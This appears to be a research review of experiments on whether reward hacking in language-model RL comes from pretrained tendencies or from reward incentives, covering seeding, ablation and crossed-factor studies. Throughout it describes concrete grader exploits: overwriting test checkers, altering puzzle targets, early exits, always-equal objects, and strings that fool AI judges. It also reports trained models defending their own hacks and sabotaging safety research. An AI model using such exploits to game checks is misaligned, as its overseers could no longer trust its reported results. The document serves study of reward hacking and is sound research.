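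| True starting rate | Chance of no hacks in 1,000 test samples | Hacks expected in 51,200 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 154 |
| 0.09% | 41% | 46 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5 |
| 0.001% | 99% | 0.5 |

The second row shows the starting rate from the test-overwriting study, in which hacking took over within about 100 steps. Five hacks would be enough if log-odds rise linearly, the assumption under which the earlier example went from 0.01% to 50% within the run. Under the plain softmax gradient, with its rate set as before, the model would stay close to 0.01% throughout.

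Finding no hacks in 1,000 samples from a base model does not refute the latent-prior account. The starting rate would have to be below about one in a million to make even one hack unlikely in a run of this size, and establishing that would take around three million samples without a hack. EleutherAI has proposed comparing the hack rate with the run's total number of answers as a safety check, but found the rate very hard to estimate. In its experiment with gpt-oss-20b, four types of exploit never appeared in roughly 4,000 answers at each of the first three checkpoints it measured. By the last checkpoint, the model used them in 44% of answers. EleutherAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on other exploits, so the result shows that an early count of zero predicts little about later behavior, but doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

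EleutherAI also estimated the exploit rate with a shortcut called importance sampling. It started the model's reasoning with text that encourages an exploit, counted the resulting hacks, and reduced the count according to how unlikely the model was to write that text unaided. Early in training, this underestimated the true rate by two to five orders of magnitude. One reason is that most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the prompted reasoning did not represent them. Most exploits at the start of training may therefore be accidents, which a grader rewards just as it rewards deliberate hacks.

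Even an accurate starting rate of hacking is not enough to predict what training will do. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the initial rate does not determine when hacking takes over, because other parts of the training setup also matter, and that a model that rarely hacks at first may find an exploit and quickly use it more often.

### Skill and inclination

A base model might also fail to hack because it lacks the skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that, in their command-line data-entry setting, models without reinforcement learning had trouble making progress and so never reached the point where they could cheat. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise the hacking rate by making the model a better programmer, without changing its inclination to hack.

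Wu and Tang's work shows the opposite problem. Their small models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step of training but mostly failed. Counting only successes before and after training would have suggested that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, when part of its effect was to teach the models to succeed at what they were already trying to do.

Beigi and colleagues found further evidence that a model with more skill at finding exploits doesn't always hack more. They trained several models in environments with working exploits, and scored from 0 to 1 how well each could explain the grader's weaknesses when asked. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, which suggests it hadn't learned enough to hack more. Base versions of three larger models scored 0.60 to 0.65 and hacked 45% to 50% of the time. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the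 highest score, 0.82, but hacked only 48% of the time, less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training limited its hacking. The base models' results show that a model can learn to hack without instruction tuning, though they don't show how often the models tried to hack before training in these environments.

Prompts also complicate the comparison, because a base model continues documents and may not treat a chat message as a request. Dhoot, in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*, tested how often four versions of Olmo 3 would adopt a wrong answer planted in a question's metadata. For the base model, Dhoot had to write a prompt with three worked examples and kept only questions that the model could answer without the hint. The model followed the hint in about one run in ten. Many of those runs were rambling text or a bare letter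 with no reasoning, so a count of suspicious answers would have mixed format failures with a real tendency.

Tools are another source of mismatch. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues left Olmo out of the data-entry setting because its developers had not trained the reasoning models to use tools. If a researcher gives a later model tools but tests the base model through text alone, any difference in hacking could come from the setup.

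Asking the model to hack helps separate skill from inclination. If a base model can use the exploit when the prompt requests it but rarely does so unprompted, it has the skill but lacks the inclination. If it fails when asked, its unprompted rate is little evidence about either. In EleutherAI's earlier work on its coding problems, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits. Fine-tuning them on some exploits significantly increased their use of unfamiliar ones only when they were asked to hack.

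### "Before" models that are not really before

The comparison also assumes that the earlier model has had no reinforcement learning. Many models that researchers treat as starting points have had some, and others were trained on the outputs of models that had. Thaman describes V3 as focused on fine-tuning, but DeepSeek may also have used some reinforcement learning on it. Wu and Tang chose late-2024 models to avoid this problem.

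Fine-tuning examples can carry a behaviour from one model to another. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the Olmo pair showed the smallest increase in specification gaming after reinforcement learning. Its starting model had already been fine-tuned on reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained with reinforcement learning. If those examples taught it to game specifications, the comparison would understate the total contribution of reinforcement learning and make a tendency learned in fine-tuning look like a pretrained disposition.

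Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, found direct evidence of this kind of transfer for a different behaviour, in which a model remarks in its reasoning that it might be under test. The pretrained model did this in only about 1.2% of its reasoning traces. Fine-tuning raised the rate sharply, probably because 21% of the fine-tuning answers to safety-related prompts, all written by DeepSeek-R1, contained such remarks. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Only 8% of the preferred answers contained such remarks, and the model's rate fell. Reinforcement learning raised it again.

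A recent base model may also have been trained on transcripts of earlier models hacking their graders, because web text now includes a good deal of writing by AI models. Hacking learned that way would count as a pretrained disposition under the definition used here, even though the earlier models learned it from rewards.

### Following one model through its training

The best way around these problems is to measure the same model at every stage of an open training pipeline. The Allen Institute for AI releases Olmo checkpoints from each stage, including intermediate steps of reinforcement learning, along with much of the training data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses three model families with checkpoints like these, including an 8- and a 70-billion-parameter model with the same post-training recipe. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* uses Olmo 3 partly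 because its pipeline is open at every stage.

Published checkpoint studies have mostly followed behaviours related to hacking. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 prompts to 16 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and recorded how often it reasoned about goals such as evading shutdown or hiding its behaviour. The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 38.2% after DPO and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but only 11.8% at the end. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the final one would therefore show a fall, while comparing it with the step-200 checkpoint would show a rise. These rates are rough, since two AI judges agreed on only about 69% of answers. If hacking changes as unevenly during training, comparing two released models can show either a rise or a fall.

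The hint-following rates Dhoot measured also changed unevenly, nearly doubling after supervised fine-tuning and then falling after reinforcement learning to below their level at any earlier stage. *Countdown-Code* measured reward hacking itself before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but its fine-tuning data included hacks by design. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not examine how hacking changes during training, leaving that to future work.

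A study that traced hacking through an open model would need several things:

- **The right predecessor.** The *Olmo 3* (2025) report explains that its developers applied reinforcement learning after DPO, because this gave better results than starting from the supervised model. Comparing the supervised model with the final one would credit reinforcement learning with the effects of both stages. Bharadwaj and Kirk had an even closer match in Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning.
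- **Attempts on identical tasks.** Every checkpoint should have the same tools and a prompt format it can follow, and the researcher should report separately how many answers were usable at all.
- **Prompted and unprompted rates.** Both are needed at every checkpoint, for the reasons above.
- **Enough samples.** Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% four times out of five takes about 8,000 answers per checkpoint. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 for each pool of problems, which was adequate because they had raised the rates by fine-tuning. At Thaman's costs of $5 to $50 per run on commercial models, 8,000 long agent tasks would cost $40,000 to $400,000 per checkpoint, so short coding problems on an open model are a more realistic choice.

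The researcher would also need the answers the model produced during reinforcement learning, to see whether the grader ever rewarded an exploit. Bharadwaj and Kirk traced evaluation awareness to the fine-tuning data, but they couldn't do the same for the reinforcement learning stage because the developers had not released those answers.

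## Experiments that raise or lower the prior tendency

Comparisons of released checkpoints can only measure the tendencies developers happened to produce. Researchers can also deliberately change a model's prior propensity to hack, then run the same reinforcement learning with the same working exploit. Seeding raises the propensity, usually by adding examples or descriptions of hacking to the training data. Prior ablation lowers it by removing the data or internal features that seem responsible for it.

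Seeding tests whether a stronger prior is enough to cause hacking or speed it up, while ablation tests whether hacking can occur without the prior. Evidence that the prior is sufficient is not evidence that it is necessary, or vice versa. For example, a model that hacks after seeding might have found an exploit without it, but later or by another route.

| Change before training with a working exploit | Hacking takes off | Hacking stays rare |
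|---|---|---|
| **Seeding** (the unseeded model stays honest) | A prior of this strength is enough, given the reward | The seeding was too weak, or the reward advantage too small |
| **Ablation** (the normal model hacks) | Hacking doesn't need the prior, or the ablation left some of it in place | Hacking needs the prior, at least in a run of this length |

Nearly all the published experiments on reward hacking are of the seeding kind.

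### Countdown-Code

The environment in *Countdown-Code* is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. The model receives two Python files. `solution.py` contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and `test.py` contains the function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the checker to accept anything.

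The reward depends on the model's own version of the files. The researchers separately check the expression against the original puzzle and count an answer as a hack if it earns the reward but fails this check.

The hacking examples got into the data by accident. The researchers had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produce about 16,000 answers and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, a common way to prepare fine-tuning data. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the checker, and the filter kept those answers because they passed. They made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

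The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, using the exploitable checker to assign rewards. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzles. When the researchers fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's answers and repeated the reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached peak hack rates of 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never hacked, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

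A small amount of seeding was enough to make some models hack, but not Llama-3.1-8B. Two models had hacked without any seeding.

The seeded models hacked in almost none of their answers when reinforcement learning began. By the sampling arithmetic in the previous section, a test at that point can easily miss a hacking rate that training would later amplify. The six unseeded models may likewise have resisted hacking only because the runs were too short for them to find the trick by chance.

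The researchers also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data, training three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. All three models started hacking latest with the 5% set. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every set. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B levelled off at about 19% and 40% respectively with the 5% set, and at 45% to 52% with the other two.

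Llama-3.2-3B thus hacked far more after 100 cheating examples among 2,000 than after about 190 among 15,599. The concentration of hacks seems to matter more than their number, although the larger dataset also gave the model more practice at honest solutions. Practice could also explain why Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of answers with no seeding but only 19% after the lowest dose. Data that is 95% honest also teaches the task, and a model that solves more puzzles gains less reward from cheating. The dose experiment had no arm with entirely clean data, which would have helped separate the effect of practice from that of the cheating examples. Lyu and colleagues controlled the dose in a similar way for flaws in AI judges.

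Fine-tuning also seems to have taught the seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a particular exploit, since almost all of its hacks rewrote the checker. The unseeded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct never did this and changed the puzzle instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it wrote an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that a prior affects which exploit a model learns as well as how soon.

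### Hacking on other problems

To see whether the habit spread, the researchers tested three models on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. An AI monitor flagged solutions that copied the visible answers into the code. The hack rate is the share of flagged solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

The rate rose from 0.04 before any of this training to 0.41 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 0.03 to 0.38 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B was still at 0.03 after fine-tuning and reached 0.17 only after reinforcement learning. The Qwen3-8B results fit the mixed view well, because the model had not hacked the puzzles under reinforcement learning alone, and the fine-tuning examples had little effect that this test could detect until reinforcement learning followed.

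Countdown-Code had taught the models to override the checker, but on HumanEval they mostly hard-coded answers, so they had learned something broader than one trick. How much broader is less certain, because the HumanEval prompt copied the two-file format of the training environment and told the model that only passing tests would earn reward, which may have cued the behaviour. The monitor's agreement with human labels was also only moderate to substantial.

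### Documents about hacking

Countdown-Code seeded models with demonstrations of hacking. Other researchers introduce the idea of hacking through synthetic documents, which an AI model writes to resemble ordinary pretraining text such as articles and reports. These documents describe hacking without showing the model being trained doing it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued training pretrained models on one of two sets of documents. One set described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, always reward hacks when it can, and the other described a world in which it never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come mainly from what the documents claimed about Claude.

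The researchers then gave the models tempting requests, such as a glowing review of a phone with reported faults, and had an AI classifier judge whether each answer gamed the request. In the largest model of one series, the hack rate rose from a baseline of 4.7% to 9.1% after the pro-hacking documents, or fell to 3.5% after the anti-hacking ones. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the pro-hacking documents, or fell to 2.9% after the anti-hacking ones. Two smaller models didn't follow this pattern. One didn't hack more after the pro-hacking documents, and the other didn't hack less after the anti-hacking ones.

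Attempts at a more blatant hack, overwriting a test function, remained rare. Nathan Hu and colleagues gave Haiku models programming problems with grading code that contained an overwritable test function and comments pointing out the flaw. The models had by then also received light reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The pro-hacking model tried to overwrite the function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the anti-hacking model. Under the linear log-odds model with the earlier slope of 0.08 per step, starting at 0.09% instead of 0.02% would bring a takeover forward by only about 19 steps. Under the plain gradient, it would cut the time to takeover by a factor of 4.5.

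More realistic assistant training brought the overwriting attempts back to about zero, but the pro-hacking documents may still have some influence that tests don't detect. In a small follow-up, the researchers first trained models to be helpful, after which the models showed little sign of reasoning about reward. They then rewarded the models in a toy environment whose grader accepted both honest and hacked answers. All the models hacked more afterwards, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often. The researchers call these results preliminary. They used up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of documents, grouped at the end of pretraining, and the documents made the models somewhat less capable.

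A later Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid and colleagues, combined knowledge planted through documents with coding environments from the company's real training. This was the experiment in which the model went on to sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the approach at the UK's AI Security Institute with open models. Their models hacked consistently but showed the wider misbehaviour only in some cases. Both studies mainly examined what happens after a model learns to hack, and used the documents to help it learn.

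### What happens without the documents

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, Meta, 2026) comes closer to testing whether the planted knowledge is needed. The paper is mostly about hacks that spread from one AI agent to another, but it begins by training single models to hack. They trained on 1,461 hard competition problems, with a grader vulnerable to the same three tricks that Beigi and colleagues studied: early exits, objects that equal everything, and configuration files that tamper with the testing tool.

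The researchers gave four open models information about the tricks in two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions during reinforcement learning described all three tricks, with additions that ranged from asking the models to hack to forbidding it. In the planted version, the models were first trained on roughly 47,000 synthetic documents that described the tricks and called them misaligned. They then went through ordinary assistant training, with examples containing hacking-related terms removed, and finally reinforcement learning with a prompt that didn't mention hacking.

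All four models learned to hack in both versions. In the prompted version, prohibitions delayed and somewhat reduced hacking but didn't stop it. The results don't show which kind of knowledge has the stronger effect, because the two versions also used different starting checkpoints and different numbers of answers per problem (16 versus 32), and only the planted version penalized drifting from the starting policy.

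Yuepeng Hu and colleagues also tested two of the planted models with either the documents or the reinforcement learning removed, and both versions rarely passed the exploitable tests. Honest solutions to these problems were scarce, so a working hack would have had a large reward advantage. Hacking still didn't take over in the model trained without the documents, which suggests that they were necessary here. The documents condemned the tricks, so they probably supplied knowledge of how to hack rather than approval of it.

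This supports the view that reward needs an existing tendency to reinforce, with two reservations. The control counted only answers that passed, so it would have missed failed attempts. The result also shows only that these models, in these runs, needed some source of knowledge about the tricks. A model trained for longer, or one that had learned the same tricks in ordinary pretraining, might not need the documents.

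Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking in Countdown-Code even after seeding, but hacked readily on the hard competition problems. This may be because it could earn little reward by solving those problems honestly. Whatever the reason, results from one environment are not enough to call a model resistant.

### Knowing a trick and being inclined to use it

A model can know an exploit but seldom use it. EleutherAI measured this gap by testing models on the coding problems in its djinn testbed, with and without an instruction to look for exploits.

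EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When instructed to hack, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits. Without that instruction, gpt-oss-20b still used about 25%, while Qwen3 32B used less than 5%. The two models had about the same skill, so this gap looks like a difference in inclination.

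The comparison also shows why seeding different models with the same data can produce different priors. Fine-tuning gave gpt-oss-20b a habit that it carried to new exploits, but left Qwen3 32B with something closer to a skill that it used on request. It is still a conjecture that this difference explains why the Qwen models learned slowly under reinforcement learning, because the group had not trained both families that way on the same problems. The group's reinforcement learning figures also included honest but buggy answers that passed weak tests.

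Recognising a trick is even easier than thinking of it. Yuepeng Hu and colleagues described the three grader tricks to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and asked whether each was a hack or a legitimate technique. The model identified them as hacks both before and after reinforcement learning, when it learned to hack under a prompt saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. But the trained model often defended its own use of the same tricks as a way to prevent hacking.

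The clearest separation comes from *Countdown-Code* runs whose training prompt told the model that it could override the checker and that the test would then pass. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly 100% of answers during training, but hacking almost vanished in both when that sentence was removed at test time. Both models had practised the exploit thousands of times and earned reward for it, but they had learned to use it mainly when the prompt permitted it. Training with the same kind of reward but without the sentence produced models that hacked unprompted. The number of hacks a model has been rewarded for is therefore a poor guide to its inclination to hack, unless the prompts it was trained on are also taken into account.

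### Seeded tendencies and natural ones

A seeded tendency might not behave like one that comes from pretraining. Jose and Stastny (2026) give the most detailed reason for doubt in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable and useful way for developers to find and patch flaws. They then rewarded the model for hacking on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests.

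Nearly every seeded run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The unseeded model learned more slowly and less reliably, but the runs that learned to hack ended near 100% whether or not they were seeded. Jose and Stastny attribute the speed-up to the factual knowledge and the favourable framing in the documents. The framing may have mattered more, because the training prompt already gave hints about the exploits.

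The documents also seemed to change the model's opinions. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked directly, and kept this view under hostile prompts and in debate. Earlier work had found that telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable keeps it from becoming broadly misaligned as it learns to hack, so Jose and Stastny expected the documents to do the same. Instead, the four seeded runs scored higher on a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, at 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for unseeded models that had learned to hack.

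Another set of documents linked reward hackers to a particular style of ethical reasoning, and that link did carry over into the trained models' behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but don't easily override an old one. They suggest that a few hundred million tokens can't outweigh the hundreds of billions or more in pretraining, although they tested only one model and one environment.

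The attempt rate on real tasks is therefore a better check that seeding worked than a model's stated attitude to hacking, which is unreliable. Seeding results are also hard to extrapolate to natural dispositions. Natural text about cheating is spread thinly through pretraining, in many forms and with mixed approval, whereas seeded material arrives in one concentrated block, often just before reinforcement learning. The Anthropic documents had weaker effects after realistic assistant training. A natural disposition that had already survived such training might be more durable than a planted one, or it might be much weaker from the start.

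### Taking the tendency away

Among reward hacking studies, *Countdown-Code* comes closest to an ablation. The researchers removed every cheating answer from o4-mini's data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than in any other condition.

The cheating examples were therefore necessary for this model to hack in this run. But the filter removed a prior that the fine-tuning data would have introduced. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had stayed honest under reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, so the experiment reveals little about its pretrained disposition. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have been a better subject because it hacked without seeding, so its tendency must have come from earlier training or the reinforcement learning itself.

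Attempts to lower the tendency below its natural level have had modest effects. Anthropic's anti-hacking documents lowered the hack rate by about a quarter, and models trained on them still hacked more once the toy environment rewarded hacking. Xiaomi added examples of corrected hacks between pretraining and fine-tuning, but also changed the environments. The character training that Khursheed and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b didn't lower its hacking on the harder coding tasks.

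*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective besides the reward. With an exploitable grader that gave full reward to vacuous answers, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a hack rate of 49.8% under the system prompt used in training. With the regulariser, the rate was almost zero under all four system prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. The grader still rewarded the exploit, so this is close to the missing cell in the two-factor table, where a model with a suppressed tendency trains with a working exploit. However, the regulariser acted throughout training. It may have kept hacks too rare for reward to reinforce, as the paper suggests, or it may have acted as a constant penalty that cancelled the reward. An ablation would need to suppress the tendency first and then train with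 the reward alone.

No published study appears to have lowered the prior tendency to reward hack, either by filtering hacking-related text out of pretraining or by suppressing internal features before reinforcement learning begins. The claim that pretraining is necessary for reward hacking has therefore not been tested directly.

Filtering has worked for text about dangerous biology, which *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities, though they could still use the information when a prompt contained it. Fine-tuning supplies the missing text directly, while reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, so the effect of successfully filtering out a tendency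 might last even longer under reward. But prompts in coding environments often include the grader's code or name the function that runs the tests, which could restore much of what filtering removed.

Hacking is also harder to separate from ordinary skill than dangerous biology is. When Yuepeng Hu and colleagues cleaned their assistant training data, they dropped examples that matched terms such as `os._exit` and "reward hack". But `os._exit` is a normal Python function for ending a process. A similar filter on pretraining data would remove some legitimate documentation, and a broader one would remove some text on software testing and security. A model trained on the remaining data might hack less only because it couldn't carry out the exploit, or it might hack more because, as noted earlier, weaker coding raises the reward advantage of hacking.

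A researcher could check for this damage by training a second model on data with the same amount of unrelated programming text removed. If both models solve equally many problems honestly, and both can use the exploit when a prompt explains it and asks them to, a difference in unprompted attempts would reflect inclination. Both should then train with the working exploit under the same reward and for the same number of steps. Wu and Tang similarly used the same training budget and optimiser settings for every condition when they compared ways of intervening on a model's internal representations.

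## Experiments that vary prior tendency and reward together

A seeding experiment changes the prior and keeps the reward fixed, and an exploit fix does the opposite. A crossed experiment varies both independently and runs every combination. No published study appears to have done this with a pretrained disposition, but a few have come close with tendencies that the researchers planted. In the most careful of these, Lyu and colleagues predicted before training which of fourteen exploits a model would adopt first.

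### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

The exploits are blind spots in AI judges, which are language models that decide whether an answer to a maths problem is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. Some judges accept a lone curly bracket as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. A model trained against such a judge can learn to write these strings instead of solving problems.

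Lyu and colleagues measured two quantities for each pattern. The false-positive rate is the share of 471 problems on which a given judge accepts the pattern as correct. The most robust judge, xVerify, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, while others accepted some patterns on more than 60%. The propensity is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, which they estimated from 4,000 answers. They called the product of the two the pattern's exposure. Each training step used 256 answers, so

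$$256 \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

is the number of rewarded hacks of that kind to expect per step at the start of training. If the model writes a pattern 2% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the exposure on this scale is 2.56.

The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote any of the fourteen patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, which was too rare to study its natural propensities. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, assigned by a Latin square, a grid in which every treatment appears exactly once in each row and column.

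| Patterns | Starting model 0 | Starting model 1 | Starting model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 patterns) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 patterns) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 patterns) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each pattern gets every dose once, while a judge's false-positive rate for that pattern stays the same. With only one starting model, the judges' false-positive rates might happen to be highest for the patterns the model writes most often, and nobody could tell whether the judges' errors or the model's prior tendency had made a pattern spread.

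Of the 36 main runs, each 300 steps long, 24 crossed four judges with the three starting models and two pools of problems, one hard and one easy. Nine used three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without seeding. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

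### Which exploit came first

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither factor.

This strongly supports the mixed view, at least for planted tendencies. An auditor who studied only the judge would have named the wrong exploit half the time, and one who studied only the model would usually have been wrong. The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they start from only three fine-tuned models. The judge's flaws also matter more for whether a pattern spreads at all. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate and 85% for propensity.

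The comparison between hard and easy problems also varied the reward incentive. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited the judge on the hard pool but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted the exploit patterns equally often on both pools, but the adjusted rewards differed. GRPO, the training method, takes a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread. Few honest answers pass on hard problems, so an accepted exploit scores further above the average, and its adjusted reward was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

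In six further runs Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns and chose each pair so that the factors pointed in different directions. One of these runs used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge:

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone curly bracket | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 |

The judge was more lenient about "Thought process:", so the false-positive rate alone predicts that this phrase will spread first. Exposure predicts that the bracket will spread first, because the model writes it almost four times as often as the phrase. Before training, Lyu and colleagues recorded their prediction that the bracket would spread first, starting at step 62, with a 90% window from step 33 to step 117. The bracket took off at step 40.

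"Thought process:" began rising sharply ten steps later and had replaced the bracket by step 300. Once most answers in a group were brackets, the group's average reward rose to about the rate at which the judge accepted brackets, so only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still become more common. The prior therefore largely determined which exploit the model found first, and the reward determined which one it kept. The same replacement happened in two of the other two-pattern runs. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six, including two in which that exploit was the pattern the model wrote less often.

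### Closing one exploit when the prior is known

Four more runs repeated earlier ones but added a rule that rejected one pattern from the start, regardless of the judge's verdict. Of the experiments in the literature, these runs come closest to an exploit fix with a known prior, because Lyu and colleagues had already measured how often the model wrote each of the remaining patterns.

In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which had not been the winner, and the previous winner won again. In another, they blocked the pattern that had won against a judge called R1-Distill-Verifier, and the runner-up by exposure took its place. Blocking a previous winner delayed the first exploit by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

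Exposure failed to predict the winner of the remaining run. With the previous winner blocked, it ranked text posing as an official system notice highest, but a false claim of authority, ranked third, won. The judge accepted the fake notices on 30% of problems, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the model's ordinary answers, so they earned almost no extra reward however often the model wrote them. A refined score that subtracts this baseline, which exposure leaves out, ranked the eventual winner second.

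A natural model would probably take longer than 10 to 20 steps to find a substitute. The model in this experiment had already been seeded with fourteen exploits, which together made up about a quarter of its fine-tuning examples.

### The missing cell, for 300 steps

The two-factor table counts runs on hard problems in which the model exploited the judge. The seeded runs, the controls and xVerify, which rejects nearly all of the patterns, together fill three of its cells.

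| | Judge accepts some patterns (Qwen2.5-Math) | Judge rejects them (xVerify) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeded prior** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **No seeding** | 0 of 3 | no runs |

Hacking needed both the seeding and the lenient judge, as the mixed view predicts but the strongest version of the incentive account does not. However, each cell had only three runs, and the bottom-left result covers only 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues fitted a formula to the onset times of the seeded runs. They estimated the natural exposure at below 0.03, even for a judge that accepted everything, and at that level the formula gives an onset after more than 10,000 steps. This figure is rough because the lowest exposure at which any exploit took off was 1.92, far above the natural level. Still, the controls ran for only a few per cent of the predicted onset time.

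Evidence for a steady effect of the seeding dose is weaker. In the core runs, none of the 112 pattern-and-run combinations at 0.3% led to exploitation, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend is in the expected direction, but its p-value after correction for multiple tests was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only four patterns were exploited in these runs, so the test had little power.

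Two studies from the previous section also vary both factors. Jose and Stastny trained seeded and unseeded models in an exploitable environment and in a patched copy, with four or five runs per condition. They used the patched runs mainly as a baseline for misalignment. Training lasted only 24 steps, so an unseeded model that was still honest at the end might have started hacking with slightly more training. *Countdown-Code* also lowered the reward for a seeded model by subtracting a fixed penalty for each detected hack. Larger penalties cut the hack rate on unfamiliar HumanEval problems from 38% to 15%. For the same model, either removing the cheating examples or penalising the cheating reduced hacking, as expected if both factors are needed.

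### Rewarding a hidden word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler test of how the starting rate affects onset. The company asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and rewarded one word, which the model could learn only through the reward. Each word has its own natural frequency in such stories, so changing the word changes the prior but keeps the exploit otherwise the same.

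"Whisper" appeared in 83.59% of stories before training began. "Forgotten" started at 7.81% and reached half of all stories after 11 steps. "Tuesday", which has no natural place in a forest story, started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe, and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. The run produced about 12,800 stories, so a word with a starting rate of 0.16% would appear about 20 times even without reinforcement, while a word starting at 0.001% would probably not appear at all. The rarest rates are also uncertain. All six published percentages are multiples of one in 640, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on about 640 stories. If so, the 0.16% for "Tuesday" comes from a single appearance, and the true rate could be several times higher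 or lower.

Prime Intellect then varied the difficulty of the visible task. The model had to write a short text that met formatting rules, such as no commas and exactly five sentences, and it also received a hidden reward for the word "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of texts contain "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every rule at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
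| Meet only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

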